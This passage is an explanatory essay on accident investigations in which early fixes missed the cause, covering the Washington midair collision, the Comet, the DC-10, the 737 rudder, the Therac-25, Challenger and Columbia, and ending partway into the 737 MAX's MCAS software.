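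Pilots and controllers had also reported the danger. From 2020 to 2024, airline pilots filed about 18 reports a year of close calls with helicopters near the airport through one of several reporting schemes, according to NTSB chair Homendy (2026) in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. After a near-collision in almost the same place in 2013, a group of the airport's controllers proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members of the group recalled that their superiors never explained why it wasn't adopted. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark the dangerous places as "hotspots" on helicopter pilots' charts. The FAA refused because its specifications limited hotspots to hazards on the ground.

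The FAA also had a computer system that automatically flagged risky encounters. It generated 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classified none of them as near mid-air collisions. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken the rules. The rules allowed pilots to keep apart by sight, so a dangerously close encounter could still pass.

Reporting had failed in different ways at the FAA and in the Army. The airport's controllers said they felt comfortable filing reports, and had filed 520 in under 13 years, but these had not been enough to get the route moved. Some other FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety concerns, and one specialist would speak to investigators only after she had retired. Pilots in the Army brigade felt free to raise concerns, but they filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the collision. The Army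 also wasn't collecting flight data from its helicopters, so it didn't know how often they flew above the limit.

Investigators compiled these totals after the collision, when they knew exactly where to look, and thousands of encounters had ended safely. But hindsight is a weaker excuse here than in most accidents, because the controllers had identified both the place and the remedy years earlier.

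The NTSB approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations in January 2026. It listed the FAA's placement of a helicopter route so close to a runway approach as part of the probable cause, according to AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026). It also criticised the FAA for failing to act on its data and on the controllers' warnings, as the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) explains. The NTSB wants the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them, so that the count no longer depends on a reviewer's opinion. The FAA had already removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025, about six weeks after the collision and 12 years after the near miss that first led controllers to ask for the change.

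## Accidents in which the first repair missed the cause

At Washington, controllers had proposed the right repair years before the collision. But investigators sometimes have to choose a repair before they know the cause. If they guess wrong, the danger remains while people believe it has been fixed.

Three types of airliner and a radiation machine killed people after an earlier failure had given engineers a chance to repair them. These cases are famous because the first response failed, so they can't show how often first responses fail. But in all four, investigators eventually found a convincing explanation, and their methods are worth comparing.

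### The Comet's cabin

In May 1952 the de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It cruised above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners of the time, and its cabin had to withstand about 50 per cent more pressure than usual. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet passenger flights while a committee of engineers looked for anything that might have gone wrong.

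The committee never found the cause, though it thought fire was the most likely. Engineers therefore made many precautionary changes, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). They put steel plating around the engines to contain broken turbine blades, although they knew of no blade that had broken in this type of engine. The chairman of the Air Registration Board, the body responsible for airworthiness, wrote that the changes were meant to "cover every possibility that imagination has suggested". Another board advised the government to let the Comet fly again, but acknowledged that nobody knew why the aircraft had crashed and that the loss of a Comet in a storm near Calcutta in 1953 might have had the same cause. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April a second Comet broke up near Naples, killing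 21 people.

The engineers had not suspected the main structure of the cabin because they thought de Havilland had already proved it sound. In 1953 the company had repeatedly pressurised a section of the cabin to imitate flights. The section survived about 18,000 cycles before a crack at the corner of a window ended the test, and the aircraft only needed to last 10,000 flights.

The government gave the new investigation to the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), its research centre at Farnborough. Both aircraft had broken up while climbing out of Rome, and the changes made after Elba seemed to rule out many other explanations. The RAE's director, Arnold Hall, decided to test a whole cabin. His engineers put a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights into a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin. With air, a failure would have been like a 500-pound bomb going off and destroyed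 the evidence. After the equivalent of another 1,830 flights, the cabin split at the corner of a window. The metal there showed fatigue, the gradual cracking that repeated loads cause.

The Elba aircraft had made only 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft 900. The Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, Mr Tye, argued that the tank test showed fatigue was possible, but not that it was probable. If cabins typically lasted about 3,000 flights, it would be odd for two of them to fail at around 1,000. The RAE answered that the lives of supposedly identical structures under heavy stress vary by a factor of at least nine.

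The RAE could also check its explanation. If the cabin had burst in flight, large pieces should have blown clear and fallen further back along the route, outside the area the navy had been searching. Trawlers searched there, and an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof containing two windows. The first fracture had run through this piece, and the edge of a bolt hole near the corner of one window showed signs of fatigue, which an engine fire would not have produced.

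De Havilland's test had been misleading because the company had already strength-tested the same section of cabin at twice the normal pressure. That had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, which reduced the stress there in later cycles and made the section last much longer than a cabin in service. In 1956, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, British rules began to require a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not already undergone strength tests. AI developers keep held-out tests separate from training for a similar reason.

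### The DC-10's cargo door

Investigators understood the fault in the McDonnell Douglas DC-10's cargo door after the first accident, but nobody forced the manufacturer and airlines to repair it. According to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*, a door had blown off during certification tests in 1970, and the FAA had ordered a correction. In June 1972 another door burst open in flight near Windsor, Ontario, but nobody died. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* explains that a baggage handler had forced the handle shut and bent a tube in the mechanism, so the door seemed locked when it wasn't.

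MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981* describes two changes that the NTSB recommended. One was to redesign the lock so that the outside handle could not close unless the pins were fully in place. The other was to protect the cabin floor against a sudden loss of pressure in the hold below, which would have helped no matter why a door came open.

The FAA would normally have issued an airworthiness directive. Instead its head, John Shaffer, made a "gentleman's agreement" that McDonnell Douglas would deal with the door through service bulletins, which do not have the force of law. The encyclopedia entry *DC-10 Case* attributes this to the FAA's other duty at the time, promoting the aviation industry. A public directive would have given McDonnell Douglas's competitor Lockheed an advantage. Two weeks after the Windsor accident, Dan Applegate, a senior engineer at a subcontractor for the doors, expressed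 grave concern about them.

On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door soon after leaving Paris. The sudden loss of pressure broke up the cabin floor and damaged the flight controls, and 77 seconds later the aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. According to the FAA, the official investigation found that the latches had not engaged properly before take-off and that the design had made this possible. Three days after the crash the FAA issued a directive on the door, which the NTSB reviewed as the response to its 1972 recommendation. Nobody had acted on what investigators found after Windsor, so a better investigation there would not have saved the Turkish aircraft.

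### The 737's rudder

In March 1991 a United Airlines Boeing 737 crashed near Colorado Springs. Investigators considered whether the rudder had moved by itself but could not establish it, as the NTSB later recalled, so there was no known fault to repair. In 1994 a USAir 737 crashed near Pittsburgh. The two crashes killed 157 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NTSB Advises Rudder Changes for Boeing 737s*. (The 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 had a different cause.)

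In 1996 an Eastwind Airlines 737 swerved and rolled near Richmond, Virginia, but its pilots regained control. Investigators could therefore ask the pilots what had happened and examine another rudder unit.

By then investigators suspected a valve that controls the flow of hydraulic fluid to the rudder and has one slide inside another. They put a valve of this type through a severe thermal shock test. Air & Space Magazine's *Probable Cause* describes it as freezing the valve to −40 degrees and injecting hot fluid, to imitate a hydraulic pump overheating in the cold air at 35,000 feet. Boeing then observed that if the outer slide jammed away from its central position, the inner slide could travel too far and make the rudder move opposite to the pilot's command, so that pressing a pedal to correct a swerve would make the swerve worse.

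In November 1996 the NTSB confirmed this in laboratory tests of three rudder units. The USAir unit reversed with the smallest jam, the Eastwind unit needed a larger one, and the comparison unit needed the largest. In 1999 the NTSB concluded that a reversal had most likely caused all three events.

A jam was only the "most likely" cause of the two crashes. A jam of this kind need not leave obvious marks on the metal, and investigators found no evidence as strong as the piece of the Comet's roof. Boeing was still justified in redesigning the valve, because it could reverse the rudder whether or not it had done so in the two crashes.

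Engineers had to check the new valve against the mechanism they had seen in the laboratory, because crashes were too rare to show whether it worked. The 737 had flown 92 million hours in about 30 years. If rudder reversals caused two crashes in that time, and the risk was constant, the fleet would have had about a 65 per cent chance of flying another 20 million hours without a third, even with the old valve.

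### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer with a beam of electrons or with X-rays made from that beam. In X-ray mode the beam current was about 100 times higher, because a filter in front of the patient absorbed most of the beam. If the filter was out of position, the patient could receive an enormous overdose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. On the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied mostly on software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six patients known to have received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

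The first accident was in Georgia. When the hospital's physicist asked AECL about a possible cause, its engineers replied that this was impossible. The second was at Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. The machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose", so the operator pressed the key to proceed, which was standard procedure. This happened repeatedly until the machine no longer let the operator proceed. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment.

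AECL could not reproduce the failure. Its engineers suspected one of the small switches that told the computer the position of the turntable carrying the filter. They changed how the switches signalled that position and added a software check. AECL then told hospitals that its analysis showed safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. Yet it admitted in its final report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could only suspect the cause. Canadian regulators asked AECL to add an independent device to check the turntable, and to make the machine end the treatment after a dose fault. AECL did neither at the time, but it cut the number of times an operator could press the key to proceed from five to three.

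In December 1985 a woman treated on a modified machine at Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires had caused the burn, but they did not match the stripes. According to Leveson and Turner, the hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not suspected an overdose because of AECL's new safety devices and its claim about them. The repair had probably missed the fault, and it also made the next injury harder to recognise.

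In March 1986 a man in Tyler, Texas, felt something like an electric shock during treatment, and the screen showed "Malfunction 54". AECL's engineers ran tests for a day, could not reproduce the message and suggested an electrical problem. An independent firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service. Four days later the same message appeared and another patient felt his face burning, and both men died of their overdoses.

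The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of use and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. She had entered X-ray mode by mistake and quickly corrected it to electron mode. They discovered that the malfunction depended on typing speed. If an operator finished the correction within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, part of the software did not register the change. After some practice, Hager could produce Malfunction 54 at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

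AECL immediately wrote to hospitals, telling them to remove the cap of the "up" key, which operators used to make corrections, and tape the switch underneath in the open position. The FDA objected that the letter did not explain the defect or the danger. AECL also developed software changes, but in January 1987 another patient at Yakima received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86 because of a different software error. An FDA official thought this error had probably caused the Hamilton accident too. An AECL manager said that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the new overdose, but nobody had installed them yet.

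In February 1987 the FDA had AECL advise hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. The pause lasted until August. The final changes included a turntable sensor and a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, regardless of the software. Leveson and Turner report that Ed Miller of the FDA wrote that he could not be certain of having found every dangerous software error, but was confident that the new protections would prevent a catastrophe. They conclude that correcting one software flaw after another had not made the machine safe, because a single flaw could still kill someone. In NASA's terms, the programming error was closer to a proximate cause, and the root causes included the decision to rely on software alone.

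### What it proves to make a failure happen again

Investigators who can reproduce a failure know that the suspected fault can cause it. AECL never managed this with its switch. But they don't know that the fault caused a particular accident, and Tye's objection to the tank test applies equally to the frozen valve. To answer that objection, investigators need a prediction that would probably turn out false if they were wrong. The RAE made one about where to find wreckage. The closest equivalent for the 737 was the difference between the rudder units, which is weaker evidence because there were only three units.

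Failing to reproduce a problem proves much less. AECL's engineers ran the Tyler machine for a day and found nothing, mainly because they did not type like an experienced operator. Their tests would have been reassuring only if they had covered how operators used the machine.

Engineers who can reproduce a failure can also test the repair, but someone has to check the results. When AECL submitted data to show that it had corrected the editing error, an FDA reviewer noticed that the data seemed to show that the error remained. AECL said that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly, and it agreed to repeat the test.

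Four chosen cases cannot show how much reproducing a failure improves the odds of fixing it. That would require a record of ordinary investigations, including those in which engineers guessed and were right. Reproducing the failure is also not always necessary, since terrain warnings prevent crashes without anybody establishing why each crew is flying too low.

The case for grounding depends on how often the fault does harm. BOAC grounded its Comets after the Elba crash but let them fly again ten weeks later without knowing the cause. Comets had two fatigue crashes in almost 25,000 flying hours, more than 3,000 times the hourly rate of the suspected 737 rudder crashes. It was clearly right to keep them on the ground after the Naples crash, and four years passed before a redesigned Comet carried airline passengers. Grounding every 737 from 1991 until the valve tests of 1996 would have been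 much harder to justify. In the meantime, pilots could at least prepare for a rudder failure, and the Los Angeles Times credits new training with helping the Eastwind crew. Stopping the Therac-25 could also keep treatment from patients who needed it, so the FDA allowed exceptions when a patient's need outweighed the risk.

Protection that works whatever the cause of a failure can save lives while people search for that cause, but it can also make them less curious about it. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, investigated why his centre's Therac-20 kept blowing fuses whenever a new class of students started using it. He found that it contained the same editing error as the Therac-25, and that the students were triggering it with their unusual corrections. The Therac-20's protective circuits had prevented any overdose. The fuses had been blowing since the centre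 acquired the machine, and everyone had treated the problem as a nuisance.

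## Challenger: how O-ring damage came to be accepted

NASA came to treat damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters as a nuisance, like the blown fuses in Chicago. One reason was that each joint had a second seal behind the first. On 28 January 1986 both seals in one joint failed. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

Engineers had known since 1977, more than three years before the first shuttle flew, that the joint did not behave as its designers intended. The main record of how they responded is the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission).

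### A joint that opened under pressure

Workers at the launch site built each booster by stacking steel segments filled with solid fuel. The segments met at "field joints", where the rim of the upper segment slotted into a groove in the rim of the lower one. At each joint, two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the booster and sealed the gap. Heat-resistant putty lay between the O-rings and the burning fuel.

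At ignition, hot gas was supposed to drive the putty outwards like a piston, compressing the air in front of it. The compressed air would then force the primary O-ring into the gap. If that ring leaked, the secondary ring would seal instead.

The designers expected pressure inside the booster to close the gap further. In 1977 Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, pumped water into a steel case at about one and a half times the working pressure. Instead, the gap opened by up to 0.052 inches because the two rims bent away from each other. Engineers called this joint rotation.

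Joint rotation meant that the O-rings had to seal a gap while it was widening. The gap finished opening about 0.6 seconds after ignition, and ideally the gas would press the primary ring into place within the first 0.2 seconds. A squashed ring also helps by springing back to fill the gap, but cold rubber springs back slowly. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who worked on the seals at Thiokol, compared sealing with a cold, hard ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Tests for the Commission showed that a ring at 75°F was five times more responsive than one at 30°F.

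Thiokol's engineers did not think the 1977 result mattered much. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, strongly disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He drafted a memo in January 1978 warning of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure", and another a year later objecting again. The Commission found no reply to either. NASA approved the joint in 1980 with larger O-rings and thicker shims, the metal strips that tightened the fit.

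### Damage, explanation, decision

After each launch, NASA recovered the boosters from the sea for reuse, so engineers could inspect the O-rings. They found two kinds of damage. In erosion, hot gas ate into the rubber. In blow-by, gas got past a ring before it had sealed and left soot behind it. Both occurred in the field joints and in a similar joint that attached the nozzle. The table, drawn from the Commission's record, covers every flight on which engineers found damage in these joints.

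| Flight | Damage | Explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | Erosion of 0.053 inches, the deepest that engineers ever found on a primary ring in a field joint | A jet of gas came through a hole in the putty | Thiokol tested the putty. Nobody reported the damage at the top-level review for the next flight |
| 6th, April 1983 | Heat on primary rings in both nozzle joints | Gas came through the putty | Nobody mentioned it at the next review |
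| 10th, February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Holes in the putty, perhaps from the leak test | Fly on, accepting some erosion |
| 11th and 12th, April and August 1984 | More erosion, and blow-by in a nozzle joint | Holes in the putty | Fly on while Thiokol studied the problem |
| 15th, January 1985 | Blow-by in two field joints and, for the first time, heat on a secondary ring | Record cold, with the rings at 53°F | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
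| 17th, April 1985 | A nozzle's primary ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches. Gas then ate into the secondary ring | The leak test had passed a bad seal | Raise the test pressure. Marshall imposed a formal "launch constraint", then waived it for each flight |
| 16th and 18th to 20th, April to August 1985 | Damage in nozzle joints on all four | Gas paths in the putty | Tell headquarters that it was safe to keep flying |
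| 22nd to 24th, October 1985 to January 1986 | Damage in nozzle joints on all three, and in field joints on two | Gas paths in the putty | Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem |

The original standard allowed no damage. After the tenth flight, the standard was based on a calculation that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and a laboratory test in which a ring still sealed after losing 0.095 inches. Then a nozzle ring lost 0.171 inches. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joints too. Mulloy replied that the nozzle ring had never been capable of sealing, and that a stronger leak test would now detect such a ring.

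Managers also stayed confident in the secondary ring after the evidence no longer supported it. In December 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that joint rotation could disable this ring and stopped classifying it as a backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials waived the rule less than a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed the ring would work as a backup in all but the worst cases. In February 1985 they told headquarters that the latest damage was acceptable partly because of "redundancy". By then an 18-page briefing had been cut to a single chart that did not mention temperature.

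Some people were trying to repair the joint. In June 1985 Thiokol measured how well an O-ring followed metal that moved away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. Boisjoly warned in July that a failure in a field joint could kill the crew. Thiokol set up a task force, which considered 43 designs for the field joint. Its members got little help from the rest of the company, and one of them, Robert Ebeling, began a progress report with "HELP!"

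In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell of Thiokol asked to have the O-ring problem closed even though the task force was still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had rejected the request, but staff recorded the problem as closed on 23 January 1986. The tracking system therefore no longer flagged it when Challenger launched five days later.

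### The leak test

Technicians checked each joint after assembly by pumping air between the two rings and seeing whether the pressure held. But the putty could hold back air too, so a joint could pass even if its primary ring leaked. NASA and Thiokol therefore raised the pressure from 50 pounds per square inch to 100 and then to 200, enough to blow through the putty and reveal a leaking ring. This was a reasonable way to fix the test, but it also left holes in the putty, and at ignition a hole could focus hot gas into a jet on one spot of the primary ring.

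| Joint | Test pressure (pounds per square inch) | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 50 or 100 | 9 | 1 |
| Field | 200 | 15 | 6 |
| Nozzle | 50 | 8 | 1 |
| Nozzle | 100 | 8 | 5 |
| Nozzle | 200 | 8 | 7 |

These counts come from the Commission's list of flights. Its summary gives 56 per cent for field joints at 200 pounds, which doesn't match the list, but the trend is the same. The Commission concluded that the higher pressure made gas paths through the putty, and therefore erosion, more likely.

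The flight record alone can't prove this, because other things changed at the same time. NASA switched to a new brand of putty on the eighth flight, which was also the first with higher pressure in the field joints. The explanation is more convincing because Thiokol found in laboratory work that a jet through a hole eroded the rubber.

The holes may also have helped the primary ring seal in time, because they let the gas through at once. Intact putty could hold the gas back until the joint had already opened, which was too late for the ring to seal properly. In one test at 75°F, the putty delayed the pressure by about half a second. The stronger leak test may therefore have increased erosion while reducing the risk of a late seal, and the Commission did not establish which effect mattered more.

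People in charge of the boosters knew that the test could cause damage. Russell wrote in April 1984 that the higher pressure might be increasing erosion, and Mulloy told the Commission that this had concerned him. Yet in August 1985 managers assured headquarters that it was safe to keep flying if, among other conditions, every joint passed the test at 200 pounds. Passing showed only that a ring could hold air on the ground, not that it would survive the hot gas or move quickly enough on a cold morning.

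### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. That evening, on a conference call with NASA, they advised against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight.

Boisjoly's main evidence was the flight of January 1985, which had left jet-black soot between the rings. Somebody pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also had blow-by. Boisjoly said that the cold flight had much more of it, but he couldn't quantify the danger. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and that the rule might keep the shuttle on the ground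 until April.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch until they saw nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. Lund later said Thiokol had slipped into trying to prove that the booster would not work, whereas it had always had to show that the booster was ready.

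The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out during the hearings that nobody could have supplied this proof. Challenger had six field joints and five of them held, so a proof that cold would make them all fail would have been false. The engineers could at most have shown that the risk had gone up.

NASA and Morton Thiokol had the data to show that O-ring damage was more common in cold weather, but they compared only the flights with damage. Before Challenger, seven flights had damage in their field joints, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Those temperatures alone show no obvious pattern. When the undamaged flights are included, all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

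We don't know whether one of those 20 flights had O-ring damage, because its boosters sank. That leaves 23 flights, including the four coldest. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 250. This is strong evidence that temperature mattered, though slightly weaker than the figure suggests, because the dividing line between cold and warm flights was chosen after looking at the results.

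The same data are a much weaker guide to how likely a disaster was. No shuttle had flown with its rings below 53°F, and the Commission's list gives 31°F for Challenger, so any estimate depends on extending the trend 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. Thiokol's bench tests gave good reason to expect the problem to get worse at those temperatures. But the worst damage to a nozzle joint had occurred at 75°F, and the Commission blamed the accident on a design too sensitive to several factors, including temperature. It was reasonable to doubt that cold explained everything, but that doubt did not justify launching.

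Four senior officials, including the launch director and the shuttle programme manager, told the Commission they had not known about Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known the rings needed to be at 53°F. Film of the launch showed smoke coming from the joint less than a second after ignition.

### Drift or bad decisions?

According to Hond (2025), in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Diane Vaughan had been looking for a case in which an organisation departed from its own norms. From her study of Challenger, she developed the idea of normalization of deviance, in which such departures gradually come to seem normal.

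In Vaughan's account, the O-ring decisions followed a five-step cycle: a sign of danger appeared, officials formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. At the next review, engineers compared any new damage with the damage accepted at the previous one. Each new departure from the original design could look small and well supported, but the total departure kept growing and nobody was measuring it.

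In a later chapter, Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why the damage did not look as alarming then as it does now. Something unexpected happened on every mission, so one more anomaly did not stand out. A flight with damage might be followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. When damage became frequent, its regularity suggested that engineers understood it. NASA did stop flights for obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but the joint always seemed to survive. (Airlines, too, learned little from near misses like these.)

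Vaughan rejects the popular story that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives. According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her 1996 book of that name, she found that nobody broke any rules and that the decision came from conformity. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's record. NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and Marshall did not report the one it imposed in July 1985.

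Vaughan also writes that everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring problem. But Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, told the Commission that he would have insisted on a new design if he had known the seal had no reliable backup. Vaughan's more important claim, that the people who approved the launch did not believe they were risking a disaster, fits the testimony much better. Those who did fear one, such as Boisjoly, had no power to stop the launch.

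The Commission put more weight than Vaughan did on managers' decisions. It called the launch decision "flawed" and found that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to accommodate a major customer. It also criticised Marshall's managers for trying to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them. If these decisions fully explain the accident, better managers and stricter reporting rules should prevent a repeat, whereas Vaughan's explanation implies that new managers would also gradually come to accept the damage.

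In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman described the same drift as Vaughan but was less forgiving. Officials had argued that erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring would fail, which gave them "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this with a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Its designers did not expect any crack, so they no longer know what load the bridge can bear. He accused officials of fooling themselves, with help from an erosion formula that fit its own data so loosely that actual erosion could easily be twice what it predicted.

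Feynman also compared flying with damaged seals to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Safe flights are some evidence of safety, but 24 is a very small number. Under the rule that Littlewood and Strigini used for software, an observer who knew nothing else would put the chance of surviving the next flight at 96 per cent. Feynman reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100.

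Relaxed standards do not always lead to disaster. Feynman found that standards had also slipped for the shuttle's main engines, where turbine blades kept cracking. The FAA counted a crack as a failure, but NASA's engineers came to count only a broken blade. They also set the limit on running time at the point where a crack had already appeared. Yet the main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, and a new blade design seemed to have stopped the cracking. Feynman allowed that the relaxed rule might have been safe, but he objected that nobody knew whether cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them.

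### Columbia

NASA redesigned the booster joint after Challenger and never lost another shuttle to it. It lost a second shuttle, Columbia, because of a different part. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Hot gas entered through the damage as the shuttle returned to Earth on 1 February, and all seven people on board died.

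Foam had been hitting shuttles for years. The original design allowed for neither foam strikes nor O-ring erosion, but each safe return made the strikes seem less serious. A few days after the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme manager held up a large piece of foam and doubted that it could have been the cause. Vaughan reports that he said, "We were comfortable with it."

After Challenger, NASA moved or retired the managers responsible for the flawed decisions, reviewed its list of critical parts, began recording every anomaly to track trends, and brought engineers into the top-level flight reviews. But the new safety office did not get the direct authority that the Commission had recommended, and the safety staff at each centre still got their funding from the programmes they were checking. Later budget cuts reduced their numbers. Successful flights helped to justify those cuts by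 reviving the belief that the shuttle was a routine vehicle.

Columbia is therefore evidence that replacing managers and tightening procedures was not enough. It is weaker evidence for Vaughan's full theory. She worked on the staff of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which used her research on Challenger to look for parallels, so the board's agreement with her is not independent confirmation. As Vaughan acknowledges, the two accidents also cannot show how many others the reforms prevented in the 17 years between them.

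The board told NASA to create a technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for schedules or costs, so that the people who judged whether an anomaly was safe would not also have to keep the shuttle flying. It also told NASA to change its culture, but gave little guidance on how. In December 2003, NASA gave companies three weeks, later extended by ten days, to bid for this work. It wanted data on cultural change within six months, in time for the planned return to flight. The winning company first surveyed staff, 40 per cent of whom responded, and then concentrated on training managers to listen and encouraging engineers to speak up. Vaughan objected that this did not change the budgets or the schedule pressure.

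## The Boeing 737 MAX: a software remedy for handling characteristics

The software remedy on the Boeing 737 MAX was itself dangerous, whereas in the earlier cases the first repair missed the fault or never reached the aircraft. Boeing added the software to correct a handling problem that pilots would rarely meet. When a sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Two aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Some critics think Boeing used the software to cover up a fault in the airframe, which would make the MAX an example of symptom suppression.

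### Controls that felt too light

The MAX entered service in 2017 as the fourth generation of an airliner from the 1960s. Its engines are larger than those of the previous generation, the 737 NG, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward.

The engines' new position mattered at a high angle of attack, when the wing meets the oncoming air at a steep angle. If the angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Pilots raise the nose by pulling on the control column, and US rules require a fairly heavy pull near a stall, which makes it harder to stall by accident. On the MAX, the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up further at high angles, so the column felt lighter than the rules allowed. The FAA (2020) notes that airliners do not normally fly in these conditions, but the rules still cover them.

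Boeing made some changes to the aircraft's shape, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It also added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The pilot's control column moves the elevators, which are hinged to the back of the stabilizer. When MCAS tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down, the pilot had to pull harder on the column to keep the nose up.

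### How MCAS worked, and how it grew

In the original version, MCAS worked as follows:

1. It was active only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.
2. It took the angle of attack from one of two sensors, which are small vanes on either side of the nose. If the reading passed a threshold, which depended on speed, MCAS tilted the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second for up to about ten seconds.
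3. When the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back.
4. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels. If the reading was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

Each movement of the stabilizer started from its current position, so several in a row could add up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column.

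Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and had already used a version on a military tanker. Test flights of the MAX then showed unacceptable behaviour near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to cover it. The stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so MCAS had to move it further. The maximum movement in one activation rose from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5, according to a September 2020 report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives.

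The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that Boeing's safety assessment stopped at Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. The aircraft entered service with Revision E, which also covered lower speeds. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the assessment needed no update. It told the NTSB that pilots had tried the extended version in a simulator and left its hazard rating unchanged, but the panel found no documented analysis of it.

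The rating was "major", less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and it depended on how quickly pilots responded. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that a pilot would notice a false activation within one second and respond within three more. In those four seconds the stabilizer would move just over one degree, which the pilot could easily counter. The panel found no study supporting these times and cited several in which pilots took much longer. The House committee reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

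Boeing's simulator tests also left out the most likely cause of a false activation. The engineers moved the stabilizer directly instead of simulating a broken sensor, so the test pilots did not face the other alarms that a broken sensor would set off. Boeing assumed that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because pilots would fully correct each one before the next.

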